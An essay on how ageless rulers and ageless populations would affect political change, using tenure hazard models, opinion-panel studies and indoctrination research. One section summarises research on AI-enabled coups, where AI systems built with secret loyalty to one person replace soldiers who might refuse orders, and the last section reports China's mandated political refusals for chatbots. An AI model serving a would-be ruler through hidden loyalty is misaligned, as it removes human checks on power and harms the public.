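Kim Jong-un's successor will be able to change Kim's doctrine, just as Kim changed his grandfather's. The Institute for National Security Strategy, a state think tank in Seoul that obtained the 2026 party rules, believes they lay the groundwork for another transfer of power, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea deletes unification language, expands Kim Jong-un's powers in party charter*.

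## A ruler who does not age

On 3 September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Xi said something about being 70 these days, according to AFP's *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality* (2025), and his interpreter quoted a Tang dynasty poem about how rarely people used to live that long. Putin said through a translator that organ transplants could let humans achieve "immortality", and Xi said people might soon live to 150, as Troianovski and Buckley reported in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*.

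Nobody can yet do what Putin and Xi were describing. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that ageing affects the whole body. A new liver therefore does little for the rest of it, and surgeons cannot replace a brain. Drugs such as rapamycin lengthen the lives of mice, but no trial has shown that any treatment slows ageing as a whole in people. The longest-lived person on record is still Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. Some demographers doubt that even much smaller gains in lifespan are coming. In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the world's longest-lived populations and found that life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 without a way to slow ageing.

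So the ageless ruler, whose body stays at, say, 45, is a thought experiment.

People who want to end ageing have argued for years about the risk of a tyrant who does not age. In December 2007, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey argued in *Old People Are People Too*, on the website Cato Unbound, that humanity had a duty to end ageing. The political scientist Diana Schaub asked in reply whether a 1,000-year lifespan would also mean "1,000 years of the likes of Stalin". De Grey left the reply to the science journalist Ronald Bailey, who thought it wiser to stop tyrants from emerging than to keep everybody mortal on their account. That may be good advice, but it doesn't tell us how long a tyrant who did emerge would last. In *Can We and Should We Give Ourselves Indefinite Youth?*, de Grey (2015) dismissed the worry by asking "what proportion of dictators die of aging?" He meant the question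 rhetorically, but people have since tried to answer a similar one.

### How much longer would he last?

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the databases that political scientists keep on national leaders. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. With h(t) as a ruler's yearly risk of losing office, the simplest form of the model is

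h(t) = h₀(t) · e^(βx)

where t is the number of years the ruler has been in office, h₀(t) is the risk that goes with that many years, x is his age, and β measures how strongly age raises the risk. (A fuller version adds terms for other things, such as the type of regime.) With an estimate of β in hand, a researcher can switch the effect of ageing off and recalculate how long rulers would last. Sandberg found that authoritarian leaders who didn't age would hold power for about four more years, on an average of "something like 12 years or more".

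Sandberg gave this result in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, which a reader quoted in the comments on Cotton-Barratt's *Against immortality?* (2022), an essay on whether ending death would be good for society. He said it came from "a little statistical model" he had been playing around with. He did not name the database or give a margin of error, so the four years are best treated as a rough estimate.

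The number is small because most dictators are brought down by the powerful people around them, not by ageing. De Grey estimates that ageing kills around 90% of people in industrialised countries, but Sandberg says relatively few dictators die at home in bed. A new dictator runs a high risk of losing power because he still has many enemies. The risk declines as he gets rid of them, stays fairly low for some time, and then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old.

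If a ruler's risk of losing power, h, is the same every year, the average time in power is 1/h years. An average of 12 years therefore means a risk of 8.3% a year, and an average of 16 years without ageing means 6.25%, so ageing accounts for about a quarter of the risk. The chance of lasting t years is e^(−ht), which gives an ageless ruler a 0.2% chance of lasting a century, or about one in 500.

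This is too reassuring about rulers who have already survived their dangerous early years. By Sandberg's description, an established dictator faces a lower risk than the average one, and some of the later rise in risk would not happen without ageing. If his risk fell to 3% a year and stayed there, he would have about a 5% chance of lasting another century.

### The few who are hard to remove

Owen Cotton-Barratt had written his essay partly because many repressive dictators die of natural causes. He thought that if they didn't, one of them would have been much more likely to conquer the world and keep it. Sandberg's result reassured him "only somewhat", because he was worried about the dictators who stay in power longest rather than the average ones. He suggested that perhaps 2% of dictators could find a way to keep firm control of their countries for 1,000 years or more, and he doubted that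 the existing data were enough to reveal such a group.

How long a ruler lasts depends very heavily on how low his hazard can go:

| Hazard per year | Average time in power | Chance of 50 years | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 16 years | 4% | 0.2% | effectively zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose that Cotton-Barratt's 2% are secure rulers with a 0.1% chance of leaving office each year, while all other rulers have a 6.25% chance. Out of 1,000 ageless rulers, about 18 of the 20 secure ones and about two of the 980 others would still be in office after a century. So roughly 2% of all rulers would last a century, ten times as many as before, and nine in ten of those would be secure rulers.

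Secure rulers would be hard to spot in the historical record. Over 30 years, 19 or 20 of them would survive every political threat, but so would about 150 of the ordinary rulers, through luck. Both groups would die of old age before a historian could tell them apart. I think this is why Cotton-Barratt's objection is hard to answer with more data of the same kind.

The secure rulers also accumulate. In a hypothetical group of 50 dictatorships, a new dictator always replaces the old one. Ordinary rulers last about 16 years, and each replacement has a 2% chance of being a secure ruler, who then stays. After a century, about six of the 50 countries would have a secure ruler. In the very long run, more than half would, even though secure rulers would be only 2% of the people who took power.

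These figures depend on a guess about the 2% and on a very low yearly risk of one in a thousand. That is roughly the rate at which Americans die from accidents, suicide and homicide combined, so politics would have to add almost nothing to those dangers. If the secure rulers faced a 1% yearly risk instead, a little under 1% of all rulers would last a century and practically none would last a millennium.

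Matt Brooks, who debated the point with Cotton-Barratt, doubted that any ruler could be so safe. He argued that such a dictator would face rivals at home and most of the world abroad, and that these opponents would have far more people and money. He cited other countries' strong reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine that year. Cotton-Barratt answered that dictators attack the people they find most threatening, as he believed had happened in China's Cultural Revolution. Neither argument settles how low the hazard can go, but North Korea counts against Brooks's argument, since it is a small, poor state that has held off much richer enemies for decades.

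De Grey's answer, as The New Atlantis reports it, starts from the fact that people could still assassinate an ageless tyrant. The political theorist Charles Rubin objects there that someone with endless life to lose would take much more care of himself. The assassin would have just as much to lose, and few people try to kill tyrants even now. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on a website that campaigns for longer lives, develops the argument from assassination more fully. It lists tyrants who died violently or lost power, and treats Stalin and Castro as exceptions who could not have escaped assassination indefinitely. But the exceptions are the rulers who matter here. Castro ran Cuba for almost half a century, ninety miles from a superpower that tried to kill him, and gave up office because of illness.

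De Grey also expects the spread of democracy to forestall tyranny. Rubin replies that nobody can know this, and events since then have gone against the prediction. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights around the world, recorded a decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. The longer rise of democracy is also weak evidence for the prediction, because it happened while every dictator was mortal. Cotton-Barratt suspects that if people had stopped ageing a thousand years ago, much of that improvement might not have happened.

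### Waiting for the ruler to die

Another weakness of Sandberg's method is that he estimated the effect of age in a world where everyone knows that rulers die and plans accordingly. If people knew that a ruler would never grow old, his enemies and friends might behave differently from the start.

People who hate their ruler can rebel or wait, and waiting makes more sense when he is 80 than when he is 40. In *Elderhood and compliance*, Magni Berton and Panel (2014) tested this idea on 149 countries between 1946 and 2001. They counted 171 outbreaks of armed conflict over control of the government, each with at least 25 battle deaths. They found the effect in what they call weakly institutionalised autocracies, which have no single ruling party, junta or royal family to arrange a change of leader. There, each extra year of the ruler's age cut the odds of a conflict breaking out by 3% to 5%,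 depending on the statistical method, after they allowed for his time in office. By their estimate, an 80-year-old ruler was about a quarter as likely to face a civil war as a 30-year-old.

Their later article, *Alternation through Death* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2018), covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and again links older dictators with fewer violent rebellions. They think some societies have used old age as a substitute for elections. Venice, for example, elected its doges for life, but they took office at an average age of 68, compared with 33 for European kings of the same period.

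Magni Berton and Panel's results suggest one danger for an ageless ruler, although they did not study such rulers. A dictator who stays 40 never reaches the age at which his opponents would rather wait for him to die than fight. If the 3% figure applied to him, the odds of civil war 30 years into his rule would be about two and a half times what they would have been if he had aged to 70.

There are good reasons not to rely on this. The effect didn't appear in single-party or military regimes, and the revolutionary dictatorships of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea were all single-party states in practice. Monarchies are also a problem for the theory. When a king dies, a relative takes over, so his opponents gain little by waiting, yet conflicts broke out in only 1% of the years that countries spent under monarchy, compared with 3% under weakly institutionalised autocracy. The monarchies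 were richer on average, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, people evidently can live for a long time with no prospect of change at the top without taking up arms.

The ruler's supporters have a different reason to care about his age. Tanaka (2018), in *Aging gracefully?*, argues that a young dictator's inner circle can expect many years of privileges, whereas an old dictator's officials have to think about his successor, who may purge them. In 1997, when Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire was dying of cancer, his army refused to fight a rebel leader who had little experience and no strong base of his own. Tanaka's evidence is indirect because he cannot observe loyalty. He shows that autocrats became more likely to hold competitive elections as they aged, which he interprets as an attempt to reduce the growing uncertainty about their future. The pattern was clear in personalist regimes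 but not in one-party ones.

If Tanaka is right, an ageless ruler would keep his supporters longer, because they would never have reason to abandon him merely for getting old. Sandberg thinks the people around a dictator are his main danger, so their loyalty could easily outweigh the extra risk of revolt.

However, some of those people want his job. In the Cato Unbound debate, the bioethicist Daniel Callahan quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding: "When death is postponed, so is promotion." A deputy of 50 who expects to take over at 60 has a reason to be patient, but he loses that reason if the ruler does not age. Sandberg also thinks that would-be dictators may get tired of waiting.

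The ruler could offer officials longer lives in return. Schaub suggested that an ageless Stalin might use agelessness as a tool of political control. If the treatment had to be repeated and the ruler decided who received it, an official who joined a plot would risk losing centuries of life instead of decades. No dictator has ever had this kind of power over his officials. The ruler would need the treatment too, however, so whoever provided it would have similar power over him.

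A mild version of the ageless ruler may already exist. The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Nyrup considered three explanations: medicine keeps dictators alive longer, they have become better at avoiding removal, or they are older when they take power. He found more support for the first two. If dictators are getting better at staying in office, Sandberg's average, which is based on past rulers, may be too low for future ones.

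Nyrup also links ageing dictators with lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Not all of this would apply to a ruler who stayed young. Earlier research that Magni Berton and Panel cite attributes the lower growth to shorter time horizons, since an old man has less reason to invest in a future he won't see. An ageless dictator would have more reason to build railways and educate engineers, and a stronger economy might help keep him in power.

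### Doing without soldiers and officials

Every dictator so far has needed many people to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power and reverse Gorbachev's reforms, but commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. In Zaire, Mobutu's soldiers stopped fighting for him.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. The paper is mainly about how a small group might take power, which has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials. AI systems that could do the same work might be unable to refuse, particularly if their makers had built them to be loyal to one person. The same reasoning applies to a ruler trying to keep power. An automated army would lack some of the reasons human soldiers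 have to disobey him, such as relatives in the crowd or careers to protect after his death.

In terms of the hazard, this would attack a far bigger part of the risk than ageing does. Take the constant rates from before, with 2.1 points a year for ageing and 6.25 for everything else, and suppose that AI removed nine-tenths of everything else:

| | Average time in power |
|---|---|
| Ruler ages, human supporters | 12 years |
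| Ruler does not age, human supporters | 16 years |
| Ruler ages, AI replaces most supporters | 37 years |
| Ruler does not age, AI replaces most supporters | 160 years |

The nine-tenths figure is invented, and a constant rate is a crude way to treat ageing, which kills few people at 40 and nearly everyone by 100. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. An ageless ruler without AI is eventually overthrown by his own side, and a ruler with AI but no life extension still dies of old age, even if nobody can overthrow him. Only a ruler with both has a better-than-even chance of lasting a century, so Sandberg's four-year figure is a poor guide to a world that has both.

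Some of the remaining risk would be new. AI systems would have to be able to do the work of an army and a secret police, including the physical work, which no country can automate today. They would also have to do what the ruler wanted. Davidson and his co-authors worry that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties. A dictator has the most reason to worry about this, because the engineers who built his guards might have built them to obey somebody else. Foreign armies would remain a threat, at least to a ruler who couldn't deter them.

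### Would he still want the same things?

A ruler who stayed in office for centuries could still change his beliefs. Studies of ordinary people suggest that political views form mostly by early adulthood and change slowly afterwards. In the 1930s the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College in Vermont, many of whom came from conservative families and grew more liberal as students. He and other researchers followed up with them in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and found that most had kept the outlook of their college years. That is good evidence of stability over 50 years, but a drift too slow to notice in that time could be very large over 500. In a comment on Rubin's post in The New Atlantis, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that Genghis Khan, if he were still alive, might by now be effectively a different person.

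Several rulers have changed their politics substantially late in life. In 1940 Mao promised a transitional stage in which private business would survive. At 64 he launched the Great Leap Forward, his disastrous drive to collectivise and industrialise the countryside, and at 72 he began the Cultural Revolution against much of the party he had built. Robert Mugabe preached reconciliation with white Zimbabweans when he took office in 1980, but 20 years later he backed the seizure of their farms. Chiang Ching-kuo became less repressive. He had once run Taiwan's secret police, but in 1987, at 77 and six months before he died, he ended nearly four decades of martial law. Three cases are too few to show which direction is more common.

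Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to rise towards the end of long reigns. This is broader evidence for hardening, but it doesn't separate the effects of old age from those of long rule, as life extension would. Part of the rise may come from illness and anxiety about the succession, which an ageless ruler would escape. Long rule would still affect him, because after a century in which nobody dared to bring him bad news, he might know very little about his own country.

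An ageless founder would protect his doctrine from his heirs, but he could still change it himself whenever he liked. Kim Il-sung could have dropped the promise of Korean reunification much more easily than his grandson did, because nobody could have quoted the founder against him.

De Grey and Rubin disagree most directly about how harsh an immortal tyrant's rule would be. De Grey suggests that one immortal tyrant may be better than a succession of them, because the next could be worse, citing Lenin and Stalin as an example. Rubin doubts that the tyrant's character would stay the same. If absolute power corrupts, he argues, life under an immortal tyrant would probably get worse.

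De Grey is right that the next ruler could be worse, as in his example of Stalin succeeding Lenin. But the people who fear an ageless ruler are mostly thinking of the most cruel rulers, whose successors are likely to be milder, as Khrushchev was after Stalin.

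## A population that does not age

De Grey wants to end ageing for everybody, not only for rulers. A country that ended ageing could still change its leaders every few years, through elections, term limits or votes in a party committee. But mostly the same people would choose the leaders each time, and many of them might have formed their opinions two centuries earlier. How much this slowed political change would depend on how fast new people arrived and how often the people already there changed their minds.

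### Turnover without deaths

Suppose adults live from 18 to 80 and the same number of people turn 18 every year. Each year's newcomers are then one adult in 62, or about 1.6%. If deaths stop and the inflow continues, that share falls to 1/(62 + t) after t years. After 62 years the adult population has doubled and the share has halved to 0.8%. The share keeps falling, but it doesn't reach zero unless births stop.

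Births might well fall, since a country where nobody died of old age would soon be crowded. In an extreme case, people would have only enough children to replace those who died in accidents or by violence, and newcomers would make up perhaps 0.1% of adults each year.

The table shows how long a new view would take to reach a given share of adults if everyone who turns 18 after a certain date holds it for life and everyone older keeps the old view.

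| Share holding the new view | Ordinary lifespans | No deaths, same births | Births only replace accidental and violent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31 years | 62 years | about 690 years |
| Two-thirds | 41 years | 124 years | about 1,100 years |
| 90% | 56 years | 558 years | about 2,300 years |

If births continued, a new view would take twice as long to win a simple majority but ten times as long to win over nearly everyone. A constitution that required a two-thirds vote for amendments would therefore protect old doctrines much better than one that required a simple majority.

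### Two ways for opinion to change

The table assumes that nobody ever changes their mind. To find out how far that is from the truth, researchers separate cohort replacement from change within cohorts. The demographer Norman Ryder set out the idea in 1965, and the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh later turned it into a simple calculation:

change in average opinion = b₁ × (years elapsed) + b₂ × (rise in average birth year)

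Here b₁ is how far opinion moves each year among people born at the same time, and b₂ is how much people born in one year differ from those born the year before. The first term is change within cohorts and the second is cohort replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) point out in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* that replacement works gradually, whereas change within cohorts can transform opinion quickly. The two can also move opinion in opposite directions.

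Life extension would directly affect only the second term, replacement. With ordinary lifespans and steady births, the average adult's birth year moves forward by one year every year. Without deaths, it would move forward by only half a year, because the average adult would also get older. Suppose that support for some policy rose by 12 points in 20 years, 8 from replacement and 4 from people changing their minds. Without deaths, replacement would have added only 4 points, so support would have risen by 8.

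### How often do people change for good?

Firebaugh's method compares different samples of people, so it cannot track individuals. Panel studies do this by asking the same people the same questions several times. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used three panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The panels ran between 2006 and 2014, and each surveyed its members three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items on subjects such as politics, race, religion, abortion and social life.

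People often give a different answer the second time, but they may be wavering, or may have misread the question. Kiley and Vaisey therefore looked at which earlier answer better predicted the third one. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, their model is

expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

where α is a constant, β measures how predictable the answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If people have settled views and merely wobble around them, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people change and stay changed, the second answer is the better guide and φ rises towards 1.

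The model showed no lasting change for 75 of the 183 items and some sign of it for the other 108, usually in very few people. One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again at the third. Chance alone would have produced about 129, so Kiley and Vaisey count roughly 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample. This is probably too low. If everyone who was only wavering had an even chance of repeating the new answer, it would take 37 lasting changes to reach 147, which is still under 2% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most items had a rate below 1% and none exceeded 5%.

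People under 30 sometimes made lasting changes in whether they considered themselves liberal or conservative, but the study found no sign of this in people over 30. Views on most questions about race, gender and family seemed to have settled earlier, before age 18. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that cultural change comes mostly from generational turnover. If they are right, a society whose members did not age would change very slowly.

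However, φ would not reflect a shift in which everybody moved the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α would absorb it. Errors in the answers also push φ towards 0.5, and four years is a short time. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six panel studies that ran for much longer, and found that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, though by much less than they differ from one another.

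Small changes would also have far more time to add up. If 1% of people made a lasting change in their opinion on some question every two years, about 40% would have done so at least once within a century. Some of those changes would cancel out, so average opinion might move much less.

Nobody knows whether ageless adults would change even at that rate. If opinions harden because the brain ages, a treatment that kept the brain young might keep people open to persuasion. If they harden because people settle into a circle of friends, a church and a party, the treatment would make little difference. Kiley and Vaisey's results somewhat support the social explanation, since changes in public behaviour, such as joining a party or attending church, were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes.

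### The shift on same-sex marriage

In 1988, 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry. By 2016, 59.2% did. According to *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017), no other attitude measured in American surveys has changed so much so quickly. A more typical example is support for allowing a poor woman to have an abortion if she cannot afford more children, which was 48.9% in 1972 and 43.9% in 2016.

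Turnover alone cannot explain the rise in support for same-sex marriage. At 1.6% a year, turnover would have replaced about 45% of adults between 1988 and 2016. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every newcomer had supported it, support would have risen by 45 points, less than the actual 48. Turnover's real contribution must have been much smaller, because older people changed their minds too. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013, support rose from 17% to 31% among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. Earlier studies that Kranjac and Wagmiller review also found that change within cohorts mattered much more than replacement.

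In panel data, Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change on all six of their items about gay rights. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal in the same period, but they attribute that mainly to cohort replacement.

So people who are already alive can reverse a majority within a generation, as they did on same-sex marriage, though they have rarely done so on other questions. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) warns that there is little evidence about what changed people's views. Rosenfeld emphasises two likely causes. One is that Bill Clinton promised gay rights in his 1992 presidential campaign, whereas leading politicians before him had been uniformly hostile. The other is that many more Americans learned in the 1990s that a friend or relative was gay. In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, about a third of those who had changed their minds said it was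 because they knew someone who was gay.

Kiley and Vaisey add that the public can pay close attention to only a few issues at once. An ageless society might therefore change quickly on the issues it was arguing about and hardly at all on everything else. That would do little to preserve a founder's most prominent doctrines but a lot to preserve assumptions that nobody thought to question.

### When a leading scientist dies

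Old people may hold up change even if everyone else is ready for it. The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it. Historians and economists have tested whether older scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, and have found little evidence that they are. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, asked instead what happens to ordinary research when a leading scientist dies early.

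"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 eminent life scientists, most of them working in the United States, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. It uses software that groups papers by subject to compare 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields. Papers by people who had never worked with that scientist rose by 8.6%, and after five years this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline.

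The extra papers by outsiders were often important. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% of all papers rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited ones did not increase. These outsiders mostly came from other fields, and few were beginners. They applied newer ideas to the field's existing questions and generally didn't overturn its established beliefs.

This differs from Planck's account because the outsiders were already established scientists. They could have entered earlier, but many stayed away while the leading scientist was alive. Few of the 452 dead scientists could have kept them out directly, since only three had recently sat on the panels that review federal grant applications and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the scientist's standing discouraged outsiders. Outsiders' papers rose by about 18% in fields that had lost one of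 the better-funded scientists, compared with about 1% in the rest. Weaker evidence suggests that surviving collaborators in influential positions kept outsiders away.

Term limits might not solve this problem in a society without ageing. They can remove a person from office, but an admired founder or general would keep his reputation and his friends. Azoulay and colleagues did not study retirements, so their results don't show how much, if at all, stepping down opens a field. Most of the effect they found came from scientists who died relatively young. Older scientists' deaths made little difference, perhaps because their hold on the field had already weakened with age. If so, an ageless scientist could keep newcomers away for much longer.

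The harm to science is harder to judge. The outsiders did not publish more in total, because they moved their effort from other subjects, and the scientists they had avoided were among the most productive of their time. Politics could also differ from biomedical research, because people who challenge a political leader may risk prison.

### Changing one's mind under a dictatorship

The American survey evidence comes from a country where people can say openly that they have changed their minds. Both of Rosenfeld's explanations depend on that freedom, since a politician had to break with his peers and gay people had to tell their families. A dictatorship punishes such openness, so a change of mind may stay private.

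The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly profess views they privately reject. He used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The population was nearly the same in December 1989 as in the summer, but what people dared to say had changed completely. An ageless population could turn on its rulers just as suddenly if enough people were already privately disillusioned.

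Germany also has panel data on people who grew up under a dictatorship. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002. Easterners, especially older ones, wanted the state to do more for people, but the gap was narrowing fast enough to close within 20 to 40 years. More of the narrowing came from living people changing their views than from younger people replacing older ones who died. But the easterners had lived in a democracy for years by then, so this is evidence about how views change after a dictatorship, not during one.

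To study change within a dictatorship, researchers have had to rely partly on people who left. The Harvard Project, which questioned Soviet refugees in the early 1950s, found that younger people tended to accept the Soviet system more readily than their elders did. The Soviet Interview Project, which questioned nearly 2,800 emigrants in the 1980s, found that the young were more critical. Emigrants do not reliably represent the people who stayed, and the two groups left in very different circumstances. Still, the contrast suggests that new generations can strengthen a regime as well as soften it, depending on what they have been taught and have lived through.

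Suppose nobody in Russia had aged after the revolution of 1917 and births had stayed steady. Leaving aside war, famine and terror, about 46% of Soviet adults in 1991 would have been adults before the revolution. The party would have had many old Bolsheviks it could put in charge instead of Gorbachev. But tens of millions of citizens would also have remembered owning farms and going to church, and could have told everyone younger what life had been like before.

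## Teaching the same doctrine to every generation

When people live normal lifespans, a regime has to win over each new generation, although the witnesses who could contradict its teaching also die. No state has fully succeeded. North Korea has probably tried hardest, with its compulsory study sessions, but nobody can survey North Koreans freely about whether they believe what they recite. The best evidence comes from Germany and China, where researchers could compare people whom the state had taught differently.

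### What schooling leaves behind

Between 1933 and 1945 the Nazi state taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum and in the Hitler Youth, which it made young people join. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects of this teaching half a century later. They used the 1996 and 2006 rounds of a national survey, in which about 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities answered seven questions about Jews. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews had too much influence in the world, were partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims.

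About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. The youngest of them were six when the war ended. People born in the 1920s, who had also gone through Nazi schools, had more hostile views on average than other cohorts, but the men among them were not unusually likely to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

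The pupils ended up more antisemitic than Germans born before them, and decades of life in a democracy did not remove the difference. This is good reason to doubt that zeal must fade with each generation. Still, nine in ten of the 1930s cohort were not committed antisemites by the time researchers surveyed them. The cohort had also lived through bombing and defeat as children, and comparing birth years cannot fully separate the effects of school from those of war.

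China offers a cleaner test. Between 2004 and 2010 its provinces introduced new high-school textbooks in different years, so students who started a year apart in the same province could learn politics from entirely different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Their basic model is

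attitude = cohort effect + province effect + β × (new curriculum) + error

The cohort effect captures whatever affected all students of the same year, and the province effect captures lasting differences between provinces. β is the effect of the new curriculum after accounting for both.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They also considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained markets and unrestrained democracy. Government documents had called for all of these changes. The students' trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made them more trusting in general.

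The shifts were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this would move the average student to between the 54th and 58th percentile of those who had used the old books. The effect of political education as a whole may be larger, because Cantoni and colleagues compared one official textbook with another, not political education with none. Only 18.6% of the students they approached replied, and Peking University is not a typical university. A follow-up survey on paper, with a much higher response rate, gave similar results on most subjects. The students may also have hidden their real opinions, but many rated government bodies poorly, and the more cautious students did not show a bigger effect.

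Since the East German regime fell, such attitudes seem to have faded more slowly than first expected. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), the first version of their study, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that easterners' stronger preference for state support would disappear within one to two generations. Twenty-seven years after reunification, easterners still wanted more redistribution than westerners, and the gap was closing more slowly than before. Even people born after reunification showed signs of having inherited the difference.

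Whether schools were responsible is much less clear. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions the teaching of communist virtues in schools as one possible cause. But East Germans had also spent 45 years in a system that guaranteed them a job, and many lost theirs soon after it ended. People who want the state to protect them from unemployment may have come to that view through these experiences rather than through school.

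### Parents, teachers and private doubt

The same Nazi lessons had different effects in different towns. Voigtländer and Voth collected the results of six national elections between 1890 and 1912, in which several parties campaigned mainly against Jews. About a century later, committed antisemites made up a little over 2% of people in the third of places where those parties had done worst, and nearly 8% in the third where they had done best.

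Nazi schooling widened these differences. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that in a town where the antisemitic parties had won no votes, the share of committed antisemites was about 4 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among other cohorts. Where those parties had won 20% of the vote, the gap was about 12 points. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head made no detectable difference. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth groups, which reached children everywhere, mattered most and worked best on children who lived among people with the same prejudice.

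Some of that prejudice came from home. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier paper by Voigtländer and Voth (2012), reports evidence that parents passed antisemitic attitudes to their children. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that his generation "never had a chance unless our parents were brave enough to resist", and few parents were. The effect of indoctrination also outlasted the pupils' childhoods. Towns where it had worked best had more antisemites even among people born after 1975.

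A state has more difficulty teaching a doctrine that contradicts what families believe. Soviet schools taught atheism for about seventy years, but it did not take hold as the party intended. The share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, according to the Pew Research Center. Some had kept their faith quietly, while others were probably adopting a national label, since few Orthodox Russians went to church regularly.

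The Chinese reform also failed in some of its aims. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but those who had used the new books were, if anything, slightly less willing to prioritize it. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted. The new books had no clear effect on students' political activity or on how often they worked with members of ethnic minorities.

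Teachers also differ in how much of the textbook they believe, and some may hurry through the chapters they find absurd. Each generation of teachers learned from the previous one, so small losses can accumulate. If every generation passed on 90% of its commitment, only 59% would be left after five generations. A fixed textbook slows this process but doesn't stop it, because teachers still have to explain the text.

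Rulers can't easily measure the loss, because pupils who doubt the doctrine have good reason to give the expected answer. This preference falsification hides doubters from the state and from one another. In Kuran's account, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join. Suppose that, in a group of ten, one person will protest regardless, two will join if 20% are protesting, and the others need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. Only the first person protests. If one of the two 20% people becomes slightly angrier and needs only 10%, he joins, which brings in the next person, and the protest grows until nine of the ten are taking part. Rulers could not have predicted this by examining the ten on the official doctrine the week before.

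### What China requires of chatbots

In the summer of 2023 China issued rules for public generative AI services. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or undermines national unity. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, counted 238 services that completed registration in 2024. It also audits models, and made companies change their training data and filters during a campaign from April to July 2025.

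A technical standard of February 2024 turned these general words into a test. A company must have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A model that refused every political question would therefore fail.

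Some officials have wanted a model to teach the doctrine as well as avoid offence. In May 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration had built a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. It was for use inside the institute, though it might be released more widely.

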